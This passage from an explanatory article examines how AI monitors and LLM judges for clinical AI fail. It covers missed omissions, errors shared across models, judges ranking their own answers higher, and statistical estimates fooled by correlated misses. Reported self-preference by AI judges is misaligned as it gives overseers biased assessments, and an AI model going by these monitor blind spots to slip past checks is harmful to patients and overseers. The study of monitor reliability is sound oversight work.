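| Teaching cases | 39.6% | 25.8% to 55.3% | 24.3% |

These figures combine very different systems, including small models that anyone can download. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, and 35.2% of those trajectories included a potentially harmful decision. Chen and colleagues didn't rate the hospital doctors' decisions in the same way, so the results don't show whether the AI systems were more dangerous than ordinary care. No patient received any of the proposed treatment.

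A monitor that checked only the final diagnosis would have passed all these trajectories. Checking each proposed action would help, but it could still miss the most common failure, omitting something urgent, because an omission leaves no action to check. Such omissions made up 42.0% of the failures that clinicians identified in the Chinese cases. The monitor needs to independently assess what the patient requires, including the risk of doing nothing, which ADVOCATE's supervisory agent is supposed to estimate.

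### A judge that already knew the diagnosis

Chen and colleagues also had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, rate every decision. Its task resembled a monitor's but was easier, because the researchers told it the patient's final diagnosis and gave it a doctor-written guide to that disease.

It rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially harmful, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' ratings. Agreement between them was 0.21 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These three numbers imply roughly the following results for 1,000 decisions.

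| | Clinicians: potentially harmful | Clinicians: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Language model: potentially harmful | 170 | 330 |
| Language model: not harmful | 65 | 435 |

A hospital that used this model as a monitor would hold up half of all decisions. About two-thirds of those delays would be needless, and more than a quarter of the harmful decisions would still get through. Unlike this model, a live monitor wouldn't know the final diagnosis, so it could miss more harmful decisions. It might also raise fewer false alarms, because hindsight may have made the model judge too harshly, despite instructions to avoid this.

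The clinicians' ratings are also an uncertain standard. In a separate pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors, and their agreement on whether each could cause moderate or severe harm was only 0.16 on a similar scale. A monitor cannot closely match the ratings of clinicians who disagree this much.

### What happens after a correction

Chen and colleagues tested ways to correct an error once a monitor has found it. They stopped trajectories at the first error the language model had identified and restarted each one in four ways, with no feedback, with a bare instruction to reconsider, with a correction written as a structured list, and with a correction written as prose. Both kinds of correction stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Clinicians who did not know which feedback the system had received then rated what followed in 150 cases.

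| Feedback | Error gone at the next stage | Error gone and next decision acceptably safe | New potentially harmful problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | – | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 15.0% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 56.0% | 30.2% |
| The same correction as prose | 72.6% | – | – |

Rejecting a decision without further feedback was no better at removing the error than giving no feedback at all. The same mistake would therefore often recur if a monitor could only block the decision or a doctor only clicked "reject".

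An AI model drafted the corrections, not a doctor, so the experiment is better evidence about one AI system correcting another than about human oversight, although the paper discusses the results as the latter. The model was given the evidence available at the time, the faulty decision and the language model's description of the error. Clinicians judged 72.0% of the corrections valid and thought that 9.0% introduced a new risk. A live monitor might do worse, because the language model that described the errors knew how each case had ended. The researchers screened the corrections against later evidence to limit this advantage.

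Clinicians also confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases. In the other 66, the system was told to fix an unconfirmed error. These cases don't explain the main results, which were similar when only the 84 confirmed cases were counted. In those 84, a structured correction removed the error 54 percentage points more often than a bare rejection did, but new problems were also 11 points more common.

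Chen and colleagues suspect that corrections cause new problems when they go out of date. For example, if a correction tells a system to treat a suspected heart attack, the system might continue the treatment the next day, after blood tests have ruled one out. Claims unsupported by the latest evidence made up 21.0% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13.0% after a bare rejection. This fits the explanation, but on these figures such claims account for only about a third of the increase.

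In the experiment, structured corrections led to an acceptably safe decision with no new harmful problem over the next two stages in only 39.6% of cases. A monitor that corrects a treatment therefore has to check the case again when new results arrive.

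## Whether the AI auditor can itself be relied on

Most of the AI auditors and monitors that researchers have tested are black boxes too. Nobody can follow how GPT-6 Astra selects the invented patients it submits to a stroke model, or how five neural networks classify a head scan as clear. Critics can object that a hospital that checks one black box with another still relies on a system nobody can explain.

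### The regress objection

One objection to AI auditors starts from the idea that nobody should rely on an opaque system unless something checks it. If the checker is also opaque, it needs its own checker, and so on. A hospital can end the series with something people understand, such as a written rule or a doctor who reviews each case. But doctors don't have time to review everything, which was the reason for using an AI checker. The hospital could instead stop at an opaque system that nothing checks, but then it is hard to see why the first system needed a checker.

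Supporters of AI auditing can reply that people can test an auditor's claims even if they can't follow how it works. Suppose an auditor reports that a model's predicted risk jumps when a patient's blood pressure passes 160. Anyone who can query the model can enter 159 and 161 and compare the results, so the series of checks ends with two numbers that a person can read. Liu and Yang's program tested Astra's reports in a similar way.

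The reply holds when a claim is specific and much easier to test than to find. An alarm can meet both conditions, for example if it cites a potassium result that a nurse can look up. A report that nothing is wrong is much harder to test. To confirm that a model has no serious faults, somebody would have to repeat the auditor's whole search. To confirm that a monitor was right to stay silent about a patient, they would have to find the correct answer another way, and staff rarely do that when there was no alarm. The hospital then has to rely on the checker's track record in similar cases where people did find the answer.

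This reply is a problem for anyone who thinks opacity alone makes a checker necessary. If a good track record justifies relying on an opaque checker, it could also justify relying on the opaque clinical model, as supporters of validation say. A second system is worth adding only if it catches errors the first one makes, which it can't do if both fail on the same patients.

### Two monitors and 500 errors

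In an invented example, a clinical model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. A monitor flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. It catches 400 errors, misses 100 and raises 950 false alarms, so about 30% of its alarms are right. Doctors who review the alarms will soon learn that figure, but they won't learn about the 100 missed errors because nobody reviews the outputs the monitor didn't flag.

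The hospital then adds a second monitor with the same accuracy. If its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, it catches 80 of the remaining 100 and leaves 20.

But suppose 100 of the 500 errors are much harder to spot than the rest. Each monitor catches 20% of these and 95% of the other 400, which still adds up to 400 of the 500. Together, the monitors miss 64 of the hard errors (80% of 80%) and 1 of the others (5% of 5%), so 65 errors go undetected.

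| | One monitor | Two monitors, unrelated errors | Two monitors, same hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 400 | 480 | 435 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 20 | 65 |
| False alarms | 950 | 1,805 | 1,805 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 30% | 21% | 19% |

(The table assumes that the monitors' false alarms are unrelated.)

A third monitor would reduce the missed errors to 4 if the monitors' errors were unrelated, but only to 51 if the same cases were hard for all of them. A hospital that tested each monitor separately would find that each catches 80% of errors in both situations. To tell them apart, it would have to run all the monitors on the same known errors and count how many they all miss.

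This can happen even if the two monitors come from different manufacturers and share no training data. The same cases only have to be hard for both, which probably explains many of the 138 errors that all five networks shared with the head-scan detector. The 500 errors are also atypical cases, because the clinical model has already failed on them. A monitor that does well on ordinary patients may do much worse on these.

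### Wrong answers that models share

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

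Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and design. A hospital that picks the two best models, one to treat patients and one to monitor the first, may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge model overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A monitor that is weaker than the clinical model could therefore raise false alarms in cases that the clinical model gets right but the monitor would get wrong.

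*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. It reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These were legal questions, and medical ones may produce less agreement.

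Some of the shared errors in such tests may be mistakes in the answer key, where accurate models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. That could exaggerate the overlap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

### Judges that favour their own answers

An LLM judge can also overrate text it wrote. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without labels showing which model wrote them.

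On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight models did this, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest. Because both rankings are of the same answer, a model can't appear biased just by writing good answers. Naming the model that wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on labels. In consultations with simulated patients, the effect was about half as large.

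The study shows that models rank their own answers higher than the other seven models do. Doctors didn't rank the answers, so the study doesn't show that the other seven models ranked them correctly.

Models may also favour answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of downloadable models on general questions, with no model judging its own answers. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. Judges could also predict their own family's text more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. They may therefore partly reward wording that resembles their own. Their verdicts were also unreliable, since swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of the comparisons.

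*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some apparent self-preference is only confusion about hard questions. A judge that approves its own wrong answer might also have approved a similar wrong answer from another model, so researchers should count as self-preference only the approval beyond what it gives other models' wrong answers. Both problems let errors reach the patient, but the distinction matters when a hospital chooses a remedy. Using a judge from another company may remove a preference for familiar text, but it won't make a hard question easier.

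### How LLM judges compare with clinicians

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, built the MedQADE test from 3,800 flashcards that medical students use. Each card is a sentence with a gap, and five language models filled the gaps. Physicians and nine LLM judges then marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained.

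All ten physicians marked the same 200 questions. On these, the best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' majority view, and the weakest reached 0.327. Each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709.

The best result is impressive, but filling a gap with a medical term is a narrow task, and the judges were given the flashcard's answer. The judge that Chen and colleagues used to rate whole treatment decisions reached only 0.21.

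Four of the five models that had filled the gaps also rated their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points higher than judges from other families did. The exception, a small model, Qwen3-4B, rated its own answers 4.4 points lower. Combining judges barely helped. The researchers tried every group of three, five or seven judges from a pool of seven, and the best group reached a kappa of 0.6947, compared with 0.6936 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even this gain may be an overestimate, because they chose the group using the same 200 questions on which they measured its kappa.

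Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, with a median rate of 2.7% on the easiest and 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained in at most 0.51% of their ratings, including the two that agreed best with the physicians, which never abstained. When a physician abstains, the hospital knows to ask somebody else, but a judge that always gives a verdict provides no such warning. The study doesn't show whether more abstentions by the judges would have helped, since a model could abstain on the wrong questions.

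Results vary just as widely elsewhere. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies that reported it, and kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten that reported it. AI judges tended to do better on narrow tasks with clear criteria. They agreed with experts 89% of the time on whether facts in a hospital summary were correct, but 73% of the time on the quality of mental health counselling. The choice of standard can also change the result. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

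The most favourable evidence comes from *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026). A jury of three models from different companies (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored diagnoses for 300 patients in South African public hospitals. Panels of two specialists had studied the cases and scored 330 of the diagnoses. The jury was stricter than the panels but ranked the diagnoses similarly, and it generally agreed with the panels better than a second set of specialists did. The comparison with the second set is uncertain because those specialists rescored only 30 diagnoses.

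The jurors showed no clear preference for their own companies' models. The largest average difference was 0.041 points on a five-point scale, though its confidence interval only just included zero.

The researchers gave the jury the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning to use as the correct answer. That leaves less room for favouritism, although the MedQADE judges also had a reference answer and still favoured their own work. It also makes the task much easier than monitoring, because a monitor on a ward has no specialist's diagnosis to compare with. The study supports using LLM judges to grade many systems on cases that specialists have already solved, but it is weak evidence that the judges can check a new patient's diagnosis.

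An AI judge may also need retesting whenever the system it grades changes. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026), a study of French medical questions, found that judges' agreement with experts varied substantially depending on which model wrote the answers.

### Why high agreement can hide the worst errors

A judge can have a high kappa and still miss dangerous errors, because kappa doesn't depend on how serious each error is. Suppose clinicians mark 300 of 1,000 answers as wrong and consider 20 of those dangerous. A judge rejects 260 of the 300 and 20 of the other 700. It agrees with the clinicians 94% of the time, and its kappa is 0.85, well above that of the MedQADE physicians. But the 40 wrong answers it approved could include all 20 dangerous ones.

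This could easily happen if the dangerous answers also look right. In one study in the 134-study review, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts, but only 0.24 when it checked altered ones.

Rouillard and colleagues separately counted the worst errors, which were diagnoses that the specialists considered risky for the patient but another scorer rated at least three points safer. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the risky diagnoses and the second set of specialists on 16.7%, though the latter figure comes from very few cases.

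The jurors tended to make these mistakes together. Eight diagnoses misled at least one juror, and five of the eight misled at least two. If the jurors had erred independently at the same rates, an average of fewer than one diagnosis would have misled two of them. Averaging their scores therefore gave little protection, and the best juror alone did slightly better than the jury, at 3.2%.

Some of the eight cases involved more than a failure of judgement. In one, the specialists had marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis did include it. In another, they thought the treatment was risky because the patient was young for a stroke, but the researchers hadn't told the jury the patient's age. Choosing jurors from three companies doesn't help when all of them lack the same relevant information.

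Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* that measures of agreement can't distinguish accurate judging from ignorance the judge shares with the system it grades. This is clearly true when AI systems are compared only with each other. It is less true when the judge is compared with clinicians, who may know what both systems missed, but the value of that comparison depends on how many clinicians take part and how carefully they work. Of the 49 studies reviewed, 13 involved no human experts, and the others used a median of three experts. Only 13 studies tested the judge for any kind of bias, and 27 used only GPT models as judges.

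### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Hospitals often can't find out which outputs were wrong, so they can't directly count the errors a monitor misses. Epidemiologists face the same problem when no test for an infection is perfect. In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests by giving both to everyone in two groups with different rates of infection.

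Each person tests positive on both tests, only the first, only the second or neither. The shares of people with these four results add up to 100%, so each group provides three independent numbers, six in total. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the infection rate in each group. The six numbers are enough to solve for the unknowns, provided the tests do better than chance.

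A hospital could apply the method to two monitors on two wards, treating a wrong output as the infection. One of the equations for each ward would be

share flagged by both = p × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, s₁ and s₂ are the monitors' sensitivities, and c₁ and c₂ are their specificities. The equation multiplies the sensitivities together, which is correct only if the monitors miss errors independently. The method also assumes that each monitor is equally accurate on both wards.

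The monitors that tend to miss the same hard cases violate the independence assumption. Each catches 80% of the errors, so the equation predicts that 64% of the errors will be flagged by both, but the actual figure is 73%. The table shows the results the method would give for these monitors if the first ward had 500 errors in 10,000 outputs and the second had 2,000 in 10,000.

| | Truth | Estimate |
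|---|---|---|
| Each monitor's sensitivity | 80% | 93% |
| Each monitor's specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Errors on the first ward | 500 | 422 |
| Errors on the second ward | 2,000 | 1,690 |
| Errors on the first ward that both monitors miss | 65 | 2 |

The method treats the monitors' shared failures as evidence of accuracy. When both monitors miss an error, it almost always classifies the case as having no error. Checking the estimates against the counts would not reveal the problem, because the wrong estimates reproduce every count exactly. Statisticians can add terms for shared failures, but then there are more unknowns than equations, so they need outside information, such as a sample of cases that doctors have checked.

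### Ways to test the checker

Hospitals and developers have four main ways to find out what a checker misses or to reduce it.

| Remedy | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plant errors | People know the right answer, so they can count shared misses | It covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought of |
| Use judges from different model families | It reduces self-preference and is cheap | Different families still find the same cases hard |
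| Have clinicians re-read a sample | It can reveal real errors that raised no alarm | Missed errors are rare, and clinicians make mistakes too |
| Compare patients' outcomes | It measures what patients care about | It is slow, and illness causes most bad outcomes |

Planted errors, like the flaws in the stroke models, are the clearest test of whether a monitor catches errors of the kind planted. In the two-monitor example, a hospital that planted only ordinary errors would conclude that each monitor catches 95% of errors, and one that planted only hard errors would conclude that each catches 20%. The test should therefore include real past errors, especially ones people found late.

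Using a monitor from a different model family is easy but removes only some of the shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' larger set, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher if two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same basic design. By the study's estimate, typical models with neither in common would still agree about 40% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. As with a medical second opinion, a monitor may gain more independence from collecting new information about the patient than from using another company's model.

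The sample that clinicians re-read needs to include cases that raised no alarm, and the clinicians shouldn't see what the monitor concluded. In the example, about 8 in every 1,000 outputs that raised no alarm are wrong if the two monitors tend to err on the same cases, compared with about 3 if their errors are unrelated. A sample of 100 is too small to show this difference, and although 1,000 would probably be enough, reviewing that many would take 83 hours at five minutes per case. In a sample of 1,000, reviewers who wrongly fault 1% of correct outputs would also report about 10 false errors, which is more than the number of real ones, so a second clinician should confirm each error.

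Reviewers can save time by also reading the most suspicious cases. Rouillard and colleagues found that specialists were more likely to disagree with ward doctors' diagnoses when the jury had rated the mismatch between those diagnoses and the AI systems' as a larger safety risk. But reviewers still need the random sample, because an error that misleads every system doesn't look suspicious. The researchers also corrected the jury's strictness by adjusting its scores to match the clinicians', but this adjustment can't fix the order when a juror has scored a safe diagnosis lower than a dangerous one.

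Patient outcomes show whether monitoring helps, but the effect may be hard to detect. Suppose the clinical AI makes errors for 500 of 10,000 patients, and one error in 20 harms the patient. Without a monitor, 25 people would be harmed. If one monitor flagged 400 of the errors and doctors corrected all 400, the remaining 100 would harm 5 people. If another 300 patients would have come to similar harm from their illness anyway, a trial with 10,000 patients in each group would compare 325 harmed patients with 305, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

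Outcomes can still reveal errors that the other methods miss. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so if most doctors believe in a treatment that doesn't work, the clinical model may recommend it and its monitor may approve it. The clinicians who re-read the sample would probably also approve it, and nobody would think to plant that treatment as an error.
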